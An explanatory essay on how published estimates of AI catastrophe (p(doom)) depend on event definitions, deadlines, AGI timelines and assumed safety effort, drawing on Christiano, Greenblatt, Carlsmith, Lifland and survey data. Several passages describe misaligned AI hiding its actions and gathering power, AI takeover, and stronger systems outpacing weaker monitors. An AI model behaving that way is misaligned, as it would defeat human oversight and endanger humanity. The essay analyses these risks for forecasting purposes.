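# How moderate estimates of AI catastrophe depend on timelines, safety work and coordination

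## What does a moderate risk figure say, and what does it leave unsaid?

AI safety researchers often estimate the probability that AI will end in disaster for humanity. They call this number p(doom), after the mathematical notation for probability. Many give figures between about 5% and 50%, which are moderate compared with the views of colleagues who think catastrophe is almost certain or too unlikely to plan for. But these figures are very high by everyday standards. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) pointed out that almost nobody would tolerate a 10% risk from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor.

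Nobody calculates these figures from past cases, because there are none. Paul Christiano, who heads the nonprofit Alignment Research Center and joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September 2026, discussed this in a series of public lectures that November. He said researchers have no quantitative model and no class of similar events to count, so any number "is an expression of someone's subjective opinion" (Christiano, 2026, *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). Such a number can still inform listeners who know what event the speaker had in mind, over what period, and on what assumptions about the rest of the world, but speakers often leave some of that out.

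### The systems and the outcomes

The risk comes mostly from AI that does not exist yet. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI able to do most or nearly all the work that people do, and superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans at almost everything. Authors define AGI differently, and the expected date depends on the definition. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ryan Greenblatt*, Greenblatt, the chief scientist of the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, expected AI to automate all of AI research and development around 2030 or 2031. He thought AI that beats all humans on the job was as likely as not to arrive by about 2033. In conversation, people could call either milestone AGI.

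Financial Express' *'AI could kill all humans'* defines alignment roughly as the problem of getting an AI system to act on human intentions and values, and to keep doing so as its abilities grow. A misaligned system pursues something else. Misalignment can arise in training, where developers reward AI agents for scoring well on tasks. If an agent learns to pursue high scores, or something that tends to go with them, human oversight may get in its way, which would give it a reason to hide what it does and gather power.

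If such systems won a conflict with people, the result would be an AI takeover. In the lectures, Christiano defines this as a situation in which AI systems pursuing their own goals control what happens on Earth, as humans do today, and anyone who wanted to stop them, even a president, would be as helpless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die during a takeover or soon after, but his definition does not require any deaths. Human extinction means that everyone dies. Existential catastrophe includes extinction and any other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A permanent worldwide dictatorship would count, even if every AI system in it did exactly as its owners asked.

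These distinctions change the estimates considerably. In Shlegeris and Greenblatt's *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, released in 2026 some months after it was recorded, Greenblatt said his p(doom) depended on the event. He put misaligned AI takeover at about 35%. He put the chance that something goes catastrophically wrong in the course of AI development at about 50%, which he confirmed includes the 35%. The remaining 15 points cover outcomes such as authoritarian takeovers and power grabs by people who then do very bad things with the world.

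Greenblatt said his 50% excludes takeovers by an AI that turns out to be "kind of reasonable", as well as concentrations of power that later loosen or end up in decent hands. His probability that AI systems end up in charge, for good or ill, must therefore be somewhat above 35%. The other 50% includes futures that he thinks fall far short of what was possible. He guesses that if people stay in control and most of the world is about as democratic as France, the world would still reach only 10 or 20% of its potential value, on a scale where zero is a universe run by an AI with some arbitrary aim.

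Greenblatt's implied estimate for extinction is much lower still. He has guessed elsewhere that, if AI took over, about half of the people now alive would die and literal human extinction would be about 25% likely. Combined with his 35% estimate for takeover, that puts the risk of extinction at roughly 9%. So without changing his beliefs, he could honestly answer 9%, 35% or 50%, nearly the whole width of the moderate range, depending on which event he was asked about.

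Press coverage tends to compare figures for different events as if they measured the same thing. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, wrote that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. CBS News reported the remark in *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. Axios set it beside two other figures: a 10–20% chance of extinction from Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, and a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Amodei's figure is the highest of the three, but it covers the vaguest event, so readers can't tell from it whether he considers extinction more likely than Hubinger does.

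A risk figure needs a stated period as well as a stated event. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) estimated the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. A steady 4% a year would add up to only about 11.5% over three years, so he evidently expected the yearly risk to rise, to an average of about 6% in the second and third years. The 4% figure alone would hide that rise, and a reader who saw 15% without its period might take it for a lifetime total.

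Two equal estimates can cover different periods. Buck Shlegeris, Greenblatt's colleague at Redwood, put the chance of AI takeover within the next ten years at about 35% in a comment under the published results of a 2026 survey of people who work on existential risk. Greenblatt's 35% has no end date. Shlegeris's figure excludes any risk after the tenth year, so his total for all time is at least 35% and probably more.

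### Conditional and all-things-considered estimates

A conditional estimate is the probability of catastrophe if a stated condition holds, such as AGI arriving before 2030 or nobody making a special effort at safety. An all-things-considered estimate already averages over everything people may do about the risk, including the chance that they respond well.

Christiano's lectures give a conditional estimate and an overall judgement within a few sentences. He said the chance of a takeover would be "something like a coin flip" if developers built AI in the quickest and easiest way they could. He hopes the true probability is much lower, because he does not expect the world to take the very fastest route. He still called the risk exceptionally high "all things considered, with realistic policy responses", but did not give a number for it. A listener who forgets the condition could mistake 50%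 for Christiano's overall forecast.

A conditional estimate can assume something unlikely or even impossible. Some researchers ask how probable doom would be if someone built superintelligence soon with present techniques. This usefully separates the technical difficulty from guesses about politics. But developers will have other techniques by the time they can build such a system, so a researcher's answer may be well above their overall estimate of doom.

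The law of total probability connects the two kinds of estimate. Divide the possible futures into kinds F₁, F₂ and so on, so that exactly one of them will come about. Then, for a catastrophe C,

P(C) = P(C | F₁) × P(F₁) + P(C | F₂) × P(F₂) + …

where P(C | F₁) stands for the probability of the catastrophe given that the future is of kind F₁. In words, the headline figure is the risk in each kind of future, multiplied by how likely that future is, and then summed.

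**Example.** Suppose there are only two possible futures. In the careful one, developers take their time and the risk of catastrophe is 10%. In the hurried one they race and the risk is 50%. A researcher who thinks the two equally likely arrives at

0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 50% = 30%.

Suppose encouraging news about international talks then leads her to give the careful future a weight of 80%. Her headline figure falls to 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 50% = 18%. If the talks had collapsed and left the careful future at 20%, the figure would have risen to 42%. Every ten points of weight she moves between the two futures change it by four points, even though her view of the technology stays the same. Two researchers who agree about how hard alignment is and how much haste adds to the danger can therefore publish 18% and 42% because they judge the politics differently.

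A reader cannot work out a researcher's estimates for each future from the headline figure alone. A second researcher might also say 30% because he thinks the risk is 30% in both futures, careful or hurried. The two researchers would appear to agree but would disagree about nearly everything that matters for deciding what to do. She thinks moving from the hurried future to the careful one removes four fifths of the danger, while he thinks it removes none.

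Researchers sometimes also publish the separate estimates behind an overall figure. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, gave takeover risks from 7% to 75% for futures that differ in how seriously people treat the problem. His later figure of 35% falls within that range, as any weighted average of those risks must. Even one such estimate can limit how probable its future can be. If Christiano's coin-flip estimate for the flat-out future covered the same event and the same three years as his 15%, he could give that future a probability of at most 30%, because half of anything higher would exceed 15%. This only illustrates the arithmetic, since he gave no period for the coin flip and made the two statements two months apart.

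### Current figures

Christiano gave another estimate in a November 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said a takeover within the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly more than 10% if developers went full speed ahead without precautions that slowed them down (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). The table lists this with the other recent figures from alignment researchers at AI companies and nonprofits. An empty cell means the researcher did not address the point when giving the figure.

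| Researcher and figure | Event | Period | Is AGI assumed? | Safety effort and coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt, in Shlegeris and Greenblatt: about 35% | Misaligned AI takeover | | No, "just unconditional" | |
| Greenblatt, in Shlegeris and Greenblatt: about 50% | Any catastrophic failure, takeover included | | No, same basis as the 35% | |
| Shlegeris, forum comment, 2026: about 35% | AI takeover | Ten years | No, the question asked for an unconditional figure | |
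| Hubinger, in CBS News, September 2026: over 10% | AI kills all humans | Ten years | | Anthropic has no plan yet to align superintelligence and is not clearly on track for one |
| Christiano, September 2026: 4% and 15% | Catastrophic, irreversible loss of control | One year and three years | No, "all-things-considered" | Industry is not on track to make the risk acceptable; that would take domestic and international coordination |
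| Christiano, in Patel, November 2026: "more like" 10% than 1% | AI takeover | One year | | Significantly above 10% if developers take no precautions that slow them |
| Christiano, lecture, November 2026: about 50% | AI takeover | | | Assumes the fastest and easiest route |

Nine of the 28 cells to the right of the figures are empty, three in each of the columns for period, AGI, and safety effort and coordination. Every researcher names an event. The last column is less complete than the count suggests. Hubinger describes the state of alignment work today but does not say how much progress over the decade he allowed for in his 10% figure. Christiano's September statement sets out what would reduce the risk, but does not estimate how likely anyone is to do it. Only his November remarks tie the size of the risk to how developers behave, and the coin flip is the only number in them that applies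 to a single, stated kind of future.

The table lists Christiano's one-year risk as 4% and, ten weeks later, 10%, but the second figure is an approximation of what he said. In November he called the risk more like 10% than 1%, which Constantin (2026) reported as about 10% in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. Someone who still believed 4% could truthfully say the same, because 4% is closer to 10% than to 1% in ratio terms (10 is 2.5 times 4, while 4 is four times 1). Christiano had probably grown more worried, since he told Patel that a hypothetical future risk had become a severe one even over the next 6 to 12 months, but we don't know how far his estimate moved. The two figures also cover different events, first a catastrophic loss of control and then a takeover.

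The gaps under AGI can hide differences as large as any in the table. Suppose, for simplicity, that Hubinger's figure is exactly 10% and that only AGI or something beyond it could kill everyone. If he is sure AGI will arrive within the decade, he thinks its arrival carries a 10% risk of extinction in that time. If he gives AGI only a 50% chance of arriving by then, he must think the risk is 20% if it does arrive.

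## How does the expected arrival date of AGI change the figure?

The expected arrival date of AGI affects a risk figure in two ways. A figure with a deadline, like Hubinger's ten-year one, depends on the chance that AGI arrives before the deadline, so a researcher who starts to expect AGI sooner should raise it even if she thinks AGI is no more dangerous than before. She may also think the danger itself depends on the date, perhaps because an early arrival would leave fewer years to learn how to make AI safe. In that case, a new expected date would change even a figure with no deadline.

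### Figures with a deadline

Suppose that only AGI could cause the catastrophe. Then, for a deadline of 2070,

P(catastrophe by 2070) = P(AGI by 2070) × P(catastrophe by 2070 | AGI by 2070).

Joseph Carlsmith, who worked on existential risk at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, estimated the two factors separately in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He focused on what he calls APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems. These outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring great power in today's world, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and understand fairly accurately what they could achieve by gaining power over people. An APS system could fall short of AGI, because it needs to excel only at some tasks, but its arrival plays the same part in his argument as the arrival of AGI does in the formula.

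The argument has six premises. Carlsmith gave each one a probability on the assumption that the premises before it are true.

| Premise, for the period up to 2070 | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
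| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

He set the third premise at only 40%, partly because he expected tests to expose many faults before release. He also noted that 50 years is a long time for researchers to make progress. He was less hopeful about the fourth premise. He thought early incidents would probably serve as warnings, but he doubted that countries would coordinate well, and he expected less responsible developers to use risky systems and put pressure on the rest. On the fifth, he pointed out that a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is still very far from the loss of all human power.

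Only the first premise forecasts when the technology arrives. Dividing the total by that premise's probability, 0.65, gives 7.9%, Carlsmith's implied risk of catastrophe by 2070 if APS systems become feasible by then. He encourages readers with other timelines to substitute their own first number. Someone who is 95% sure of feasibility by 2070 and agrees with him about everything else would get 7.5%.

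The 7.9% still depends on the deadline, because a catastrophe may come some years after the technology. In AI 2027, a scenario that the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in 2025, superintelligence arrives in December 2027 and kills nearly everyone in 2030. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, discussed this gap in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, an interview on the podcast AXRP. The AI in the story spends the time building up industry so that it can survive without people. If a similar AI arrived in 2069 and took as long, the catastrophe would come after Carlsmith's deadline. Carlsmith accepts that his number would be higher if the deadline were later, or if he assumed that someone does develop sufficiently advanced systems.

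In May 2022, about a year after making the report public, Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to above 10%. He gave only the new total, but earlier timelines are unlikely to explain the whole increase. Even if he had become certain of the first premise, that APS systems would be feasible by 2070, the other five would still multiply to only 7.9%. In the original report he said he might add a percentage point or two for catastrophes that don't fit the six premises. With that certainty and the full two points, the total could reach about 11%. More likely, he had also become more worried about some of the later premises.

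The date was a small part of his uncertainty. When he tried low and high values for all the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. Raising only the first premise, from 65% to 100%, adds less than three percentage points.

Estimates with distant deadlines change even less for people who expect AGI in the 2030s. A researcher who is already 95% sure of AGI by 2100 would raise her figure by only about a twentieth if she became certain of it and changed nothing else. Estimates with near deadlines are much more sensitive to the arrival date. In the AXRP interview, Lifland gave 2035 as his median date for AGI, meaning he thought it as likely as not to arrive by then. On that forecast, the chance of AGI arriving within the period covered by a ten-year estimate made in 2026 is only slightly more than half, and the estimate would rise considerably if he came to expect AGI five years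 sooner.

### Estimates for different arrival dates

In 2022 Lifland polled readers of an online forum on the probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI if AGI arrived in each of five periods, from before 2025 to after 2060. He knew of no earlier survey that had asked this. He also published his own answers and the probability he gave to AGI arriving in each period, which he used as the weights for his headline figure.

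The table shows his answers, Ryan Greenblatt's, and those of a respondent with the username sbowman. The last two columns give each person's average under two sets of weights. One set is Lifland's from 2022. The other illustrates a much earlier arrival, with half the probability on 2025–2030 and none before 2025, since that period has passed without AGI.

| | Before 2025 | 2025–30 | 2030–40 | 2040–60 | After 2060 | Average, 2022 weights | Average, illustrative weights |
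|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland | 65% | 60% | 55% | 50% | 45% | 50.5% | 56.5% |
| Greenblatt | 73% | 53% | 41% | 30% | 28% | 34.6% | 45.3% |
| sbowman | 25% | 18% | 15% | 35% | 45% | 31.7% | 20.0% |
| Lifland's 2022 weights | 1% | 8% | 28% | 25% | 38% | | |
| Illustrative weights | 0% | 50% | 35% | 10% | 5% | | |

For Lifland, the first average is

0.01 × 65% + 0.08 × 60% + 0.28 × 55% + 0.25 × 50% + 0.38 × 45% = 50.45%,

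which agrees with the overall risk of about 50% that he stated at the time. Greenblatt's 34.6% combines his answers with Lifland's dates, so it is not a figure that Greenblatt himself gave.

Switching to the illustrative weights raises Lifland's average by 6 points. It raises Greenblatt's by nearly 11, because Greenblatt's answers fall more steeply over time, and lowers sbowman's by nearly 12. If all three came to expect AGI much sooner, Lifland and Greenblatt would therefore report a higher risk and sbowman a lower one.

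Putting half the probability of AGI before 2030 is an aggressive forecast. Weights of 0, 25, 45, 20 and 10% on the five periods put the median near 2035, which is closer to what Lifland has said recently. With these weights, the average estimate is 54.3% for Lifland, 40.5% for Greenblatt and 22.8% for sbowman. Lifland's answers for the remaining periods range from 45% to 60%, so his average would stay within that range however his timelines changed.

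Most respondents thought AGI would be more dangerous if it arrived early. Of the 36 who answered for both the earliest and the latest period, 34 gave a lower risk for the latest. Estimates fell among both optimists and pessimists. The researcher Katja Grace's fell from 12% for 2025–2030 to 4% for after 2060, while that of Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the work on AI 2027, fell from 95% for before 2025 to 50% for after 2060. The two exceptions were sbowman and matthew.vandermerwe. The latter gave estimates for three of the periods, which rose from 28% to 36% to 63%.

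The poll is weak evidence about researchers in general. Anyone on the forum could answer, and some people voted twice, including Kokotajlo, who appears under two accounts. Lifland also didn't define AGI in his question, and one reader asked what he meant by it. But each person answered for several dates, so the poll does show how individual estimates of the risk changed with the arrival date.

Explaining his own answers, Lifland said timelines mattered "a fair bit but not an overwhelming amount", and mattered most in futures where hard technical work solves alignment without much help from governance. A later arrival would give that work more time and let the field grow, but it might not give researchers more time with powerful AI systems, which are the most useful to study. A later race might also have leaders who cared nothing about alignment, which would make an agreement to slow down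 harder to reach. But a later arrival would probably come after more incidents that served as warnings, and he guessed that extra time was slightly good for coordination overall.

### What Lifland and Greenblatt say now

Lifland's AGI forecast has moved much earlier. In 2022 he gave AGI a 37% chance of arriving before 2040 and a 62% chance before 2060, so his median was around 2050. In the AXRP interview, evidently recorded before April 2026, his median was 2035 for AI that beats top human experts at almost every cognitive task. He gave 2036 for superintelligence and 2032 for an "automated coder", meaning AI good enough that an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. He was still very uncertain, giving the automated coder about a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 and about a 25% chance of arriving only after the late 2030s.

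The forecasts have moved again since then. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo brought his median for the automated coder forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland made a similar change, from early 2032 to mid-2030 according to the news item *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026). In August, AI Futures Project again reported slightly earlier dates. By then the group had tried predicting the automated coder's arrival in three ways, using the length of coding tasks AI can do, how much AI speeds up programmers, and AI companies' revenue. The three methods gave similar dates, though the forecasters chose many inputs by judgement.

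The August update also clarified that the group's dates now forecast when AI would reach each milestone if development went as fast as is technically feasible, without government action to slow it down. Earlier forecasts had been unclear about this, and some forecasters' assumptions had differed from what the group's published notes implied. Because the new dates are conditional, they cannot serve directly as weights for an overall risk figure. A reader would first have to allow for the chance of a slowdown, which would move some of the probability to later years.

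Lifland has not published a new set of risks for different dates. In the interview he called himself "generally confused about the chance that alignment would go well". Online lists of p(doom) figures give about 35–40% for him but don't specify the event or period. If that is right, his figure has fallen since 2022 even though he now expects AGI about 15 years sooner. The change in expected dates can't explain the drop by itself, because the lowest of his old answers for any date was 45%. Either he now thinks AGI is less dangerous in at least some periods, or the newer figure refers to a narrower event.

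The same check gives a less clear result for Greenblatt. With his recent median of about 2033 for AI that beats all humans on the job, his 2022 answers could average at most 47%, and would probably average in the low 40s. His current 50% for any catastrophic failure is higher than that, while his 35% for misaligned takeover is lower. We don't know which of these is closer to the "existential catastrophe" he had in mind in the poll, so we can't tell whether he has become more or less worried about AGI at a given date.

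### Why an earlier arrival might be more dangerous

The people who answered the poll mostly agreed about the direction of the effect, but few gave reasons. Forethought, a research organisation, gives several in *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?*, which it describes as a rough research note. The note compares three futures, in which AI can do all of AI research and development by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045, and concludes that the risk of AI takeover is probably lower when the date is later.

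One reason is that more people and money would be available. Forethought estimates that the effective altruism community, which supports a good deal of AI safety work, has grown by 10–25% a year. At those rates it would be between two and six times as large in 2035 as in 2027, and between about 6 and 56 times as large by 2045. Growth over 18 years is very hard to predict, and the movement might also shrink or drift away from its aims. Other institutions might matter more, since a later date would give governments and philanthropists longer to notice the danger and start spending money to reduce it.

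Eight or eighteen more years of progress in mathematics, philosophy, cybersecurity and other fields could also produce ideas that help with alignment or with governing AI, and AI at about today's level could speed up the work. However, a longer wait might make some of today's safety research less useful. Carlsmith notes that timelines affect how much evidence present systems give about future risks. Researchers can already experiment on systems similar to an AGI that arrives soon, but they may have spent years studying the wrong kind of system if AGI arrives in 2045 by some other method.

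Forethought's remaining reason is takeoff speed, or how fast AI improves once it can do AI research itself. AI could speed up its own progress by writing better software, designing better chips or producing more chips. Software improvements take the least time, and developers will probably automate that work first. If AGI arrives early, software is therefore likely to drive the takeoff, which makes a fast takeoff more probable. A later arrival would also suggest that each improvement is hard to make, so improvements after AGI would tend to be slow as well.

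Lifland made much the same point on the AXRP podcast. If developers fully automate coding within a year, they must have needed relatively little computing power and few new ideas to do it, and they will probably also need less of both to reach superintelligence than they otherwise would. His median estimate for the time from the automated coder to superintelligence was two years, but he thought there was about a 20% chance that it would take more than ten.

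A fast takeoff would be dangerous because many safety plans use weaker, trusted AI systems to monitor stronger, untrusted ones. The weaker systems might also harden important computer systems against attack or help with alignment research, but they would be much less useful if the stronger systems quickly got too far ahead. People would also have less time to notice and fix problems. Carlsmith argues that gradual progress would let society learn from smaller failures and respond with recalls, new laws or international agreements.

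This reason differs from the other two because an early date does not cause a fast takeoff. Both would happen because AI turned out to be easy to improve, whereas more researchers and more knowledge would come from the extra years themselves. Greenblatt may have given a higher risk for 2025–2030 than for 2040–2060 partly because early arrival would be evidence that AI is easy to improve. If companies simply agreed to wait, they would not necessarily reduce the risk by the full difference.

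Forethought thinks the most convincing counterargument is that current methods may be unusually safe. Today's AI models first learn from an enormous amount of human writing, which gives them a deep understanding of human values, so developers may find it fairly easy to then train them to act on those values. An AI trained only to win strategy games such as StarCraft would be much harder to teach. If AGI comes soon, developers will probably build it with present methods, while a later AGI might be built with less safe ones.

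This argument supports a lower risk only to the extent that human-like understanding survives further training. According to Lifland, Kokotajlo's early forecasts for AI 2027 rested on the idea that developers mainly needed to train AI much more on long, multi-step tasks. Such training rewards results, and as it grew it could become more like learning to win at StarCraft. So AGI might arrive soon and still lack much of the safety Forethought hopes for. The argument also depends more on the training method than on the date. If developers were still using present methods in 2045, AGI arriving then would have the same safety advantage.

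These reasons all concern AI takeover. For wider events, such as existential catastrophe, a later date has other disadvantages. Forethought expects authoritarian countries to have more influence over a late transition, because China would have had time to catch up in AI and chip production. A longer wait would also mean more years of exposure to engineered pandemics and great-power wars. An early arrival, however, carries a greater risk that a handful of people seize control.

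To compare these dangers, two people at Forethought estimated how good the future would be if there were no AI takeover, on a scale where 0 is as bad as a takeover and 1 is the best achievable future. One gave 0.21 for AI that automates its own research by 2027, 0.27 for 2035 and 0.14 for 2045. The other gave 0.044, 0.068 and 0.043. Both scored 2035 highest, although their scores for the same date differed by a factor of three to five. They said that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have ranked 2027 highest.

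These estimates do suggest one way that risk could rise if AGI arrives later. Someone who was not very worried about takeover but was worried about authoritarian rule could reasonably give answers like sbowman's, low for the 2030s and higher for later periods. The poll recorded no reasons, so the two exceptions may have had others in mind.

### Comparing people who expect different dates

In a more recent survey, from February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leading people in the field, questioned those due to attend. They asked for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100, and the year by which respondents thought AGI had a 50% chance of existing. Fifty-nine people agreed to share their answers publicly.

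The survey defined AGI as AI able to fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy, doing each job better and more cheaply than people. AGI counted as having arrived once someone could build the machines, even if no one had adopted them. Several respondents said they gave later dates because the definition included physical work.

| | Risk before 2100 | Year with a 50% chance of AGI |
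|---|---|---|
| Median | 25% | 2033 |
| Mean | 34% | 2034 |
| Middle half of answers | 14–50% | 2031–2036 |
| Full range | 5–95% | 2027–2045 |

The mean risk is higher than the median because a minority gave very high answers. Nine of the 59 respondents put the risk at 70% or more. Respondents understood the event in different ways. One put extinction below 10% but thought disempowerment was a significant possibility, though one that might not make the future bad. Another would not count disempowerment if human preferences, after reflection, still had a major influence on the future.

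People who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher risk estimates, but the relationship was weak. The correlation between a respondent's AGI year and risk estimate was −0.25, where −1 would be a perfect downward line and 0 would be no linear relationship. Squaring the correlation shows that a straight line through the AGI dates would account for only about 6% of the variation in risk estimates. The correlation is also not clearly different from zero. If the 59 respondents had been a random sample of a larger group, the usual 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.48 to just above 0.

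The people polled at the summit were far from a random sample. In a comment on the published results, one critic said the summit drew heavily on people who already shared a particular set of views, which he guessed covered about 30% of thinking on AI safety and existential risk. He also objected that the organisers had recommended memos by prominent members of the community to attendees, then polled the attendees and presented the results as the views of the field's leaders. An organiser accepted that the group was selected for its interest in existential risk, but thought the memos had less influence than the critic suggested, because many people had probably answered before reading them.

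Another commenter pointed out that selection could affect the date estimates as well as the risk estimates. People who think AGI is far away have less reason to work in AI safety, so they are less likely to attend such a meeting. A third commenter compared the summit answers with a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. There, the middle half of median dates for full automation ranged from about 2045 to beyond 2120. The two surveys used different definitions and took place more than two years apart, but the gap is too large to ignore. The summit figures describe a small group of people who are mostly worried about AI and expect AGI soon.

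Even a perfect sample could not have shown how much one person's estimate of the risk depends on the date, because the correlation compares different people, who disagree about many things besides timelines. Suppose three researchers expect AGI in 2030, 2035 and 2040, and put the risk at 50%, 30% and 10% respectively. The correlation between their dates and their estimates is −1. Yet each of them might think the risk is the same whenever AGI arrives, in which case the first would still say 50% if she came to expect AGI in 2040. Her estimate could be higher than the others' because she is more pessimistic about alignment, and her date earlier because she is more impressed by recent progress.

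A survey can also link later AGI with higher risk even when its respondents believe that later AGI would be safer. In the 2022 poll, both Lifland and Greenblatt thought that AGI would be less dangerous if it came later. If Greenblatt had been sure that it would arrive in the 2030s, and Lifland that it would arrive after 2060, their overall risk estimates would have been 41% and 45% respectively. A survey that asked only for those estimates and their expected dates would have found the higher risk with the later date.

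The summit survey's 2100 deadline also affects the answers. Someone whose median date for AGI is 2045 probably assigns a higher probability to AGI arriving after 2100 than someone whose median is 2030, and that alone would lower the first person's answer a little. To separate this effect from the others, the organisers would have had to ask each person for the risk at several arrival dates, as Lifland did in 2022.

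## How much safety work do the figures assume?

A later date for AGI leaves more time for safety effort, meaning any work that lowers the risk, whether by independent researchers, AI companies, governments or AI systems. The extra time only helps if they use it, so an all-things-considered estimate includes a guess about how much work they will do and how well it will go. Researchers rarely publish that guess. The simplest way to find it is to ask the same researcher for a second estimate, assuming less effort, and compare the two.

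Paul Christiano gave both kinds of estimate in 2023. People often asked him how likely a really bad outcome from AI was, and his answer depended on what they meant, so he published a list of probabilities for different versions of the question.

| Event | Probability |
|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22% |
| Takeover by AI systems that humans build (part of the 22%) | 15% |
| Takeover by later systems that AI builds (part of the 22%) | 7% |
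| Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI | 20% |
| Most humans die in that time because of a takeover (part of the 20%) | 11% |
| Humanity irreversibly damages its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% |

He used "powerful AI" to mean AI able to make human labour obsolete. The 46% consists of the 22% for takeover, 9 points for futures in which most people die for some other reason, and 15 points for futures in which most people survive and no AI takes over, but humanity still ruins its prospects.

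He warned that the numbers were very imprecise, and that he might say 33% one day and 66% the next without learning anything new. He advised readers not to defer even to the 15%, the only figure with much connection to his research.

One reader asked whether the numbers allowed for prevention. Christiano replied that they were all-things-considered estimates, which accounted for people doing their best to prevent the risk. So his 15% is the risk he expected to remain after a good deal of work.

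### The risk without any effort

Christiano estimated the risk in a world with less effort during an argument with another reader, who put the chance of disaster at 95% or more if governance was absent or mostly ineffective. He guessed that a takeover would be 50% likely with no policy effort to avoid it, compared with 22% with realistic efforts. He thought companies might solve the problem even without new policies, because they wanted a good product or because their staff and leaders were at least a little worried.

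In a further reply, he limited the 50% to takeover by systems that humans build, so the matching overall figure was 15% instead of 22%. He also changed the condition from no policy effort to no effort of any kind. In the first version, realistic policy removes 28 of the 50 points, or 56% of the risk, while in the second, everyone's efforts together remove 35 points, or 70%. A reader who saw only the first reply would credit policy alone with a reduction that, in the second, also depends on companies and researchers.

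Christiano added that if nobody ever made an effort to prevent it, an eventual takeover would be perhaps 80–90% likely, provided nothing else went wrong first. This is higher than 50% because a world that survived the first dangerous systems would still have to survive their successors. For example, if each of three generations of AI carried a 50% risk of takeover, the chance of a takeover by the end of the third would be 1 − 0.5³ = 87.5%. Christiano did not say how he reached his range.

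He also doubted that "no effort" was a fully coherent possibility. Voluntary measures are hard to separate from regulation, and AI developers and users have ordinary reasons to keep it under control. Asked what he was imagining, he said developers would still sell AI to police forces and armies, which would use it to enforce the law and win wars. He was ruling out a set of new laws against AI, but police would still enforce existing laws.

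Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), Christiano's best-known invention, shows how hard it is to imagine AI development without safety work. People compare a model's answers, and developers train the model to give the kind of answer those people prefer. Christiano helped develop RLHF at OpenAI to make AI do what people want. According to BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"*, Geoffrey Hinton said that RLHF made it possible to release today's chatbots to the public and gave OpenAI a huge advantage over Google. If a world with no safety effort has no RLHF, it may also have no chatbot industry, and AGI might arrive later there. But if companies in that world use RLHF, they are already doing some safety work.

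The other reader later explained that his 95% assumed that whatever measures people tried would be insufficient, however large the risk was. He thought that only luck or a miracle could then save the world. On that reading, the 95% is close to true by definition, because measures are insufficient when they fail to prevent a disaster. We can learn little from it about how hard the problem is or how hard anyone would have to work on it.

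### Four levels of effort

Published estimates tend to assume one of four levels of effort.

| Baseline | What people do about the risk |
|---|---|
| No effort | Nothing, even when it would make a product better |
| Commercial self-interest | Companies fix the faults that would lose them customers, bring lawsuits or frighten their own staff |
| Today's effort continued | Research, testing and rules carry on at about their present level |
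| Expected effort | People respond as the danger grows or becomes clearer, well or badly |

An all-things-considered estimate uses the last of these. Christiano's 50% began near the second level and moved to the first.

The third level is ambiguous because safety practices change. Rohin Shah, who leads work on AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, said in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that two or three years earlier, many people had wanted to train models on more alignment research so that the models could help with it. He said that most opinion had since reversed. Developers would now rather remove such material, because a model might learn from it to act like a malicious AI or to evade planned safeguards. Continuing today's effort could therefore mean keeping today's methods or replacing them with the same care, and these might lead to quite different risks.

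In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, compared the third and fourth levels. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at 1 in 10 from unaligned AI and 1 in 6 from all causes. Both figures allow for the likelihood that people will make serious efforts to respond to growing risks. He said the figures would have been substantially higher if he had assumed that concern and resources stayed the same. He likened the situation to Russian roulette with two bullets in the gun, one of which he expected humanity to remove in time.

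With six chambers, this means he expected the response to halve the total risk, from 1 in 3 to 1 in 6. If the response also halved the risk from AI, then with no increase in effort that risk would be 20%. But he applied the comparison only to the total, and may have expected people to respond better to some dangers than to others.

### Shah and Cotra on commercial self-interest

Shah's best-known estimate appears to assume much less safety work than Ord's. In August 2019, the research group AI Impacts asked him how likely things were to go well "without additional intervention by us doing safety research or something like that". He answered 80 to 90%, then settled on 90%, though he said this felt far too confident.

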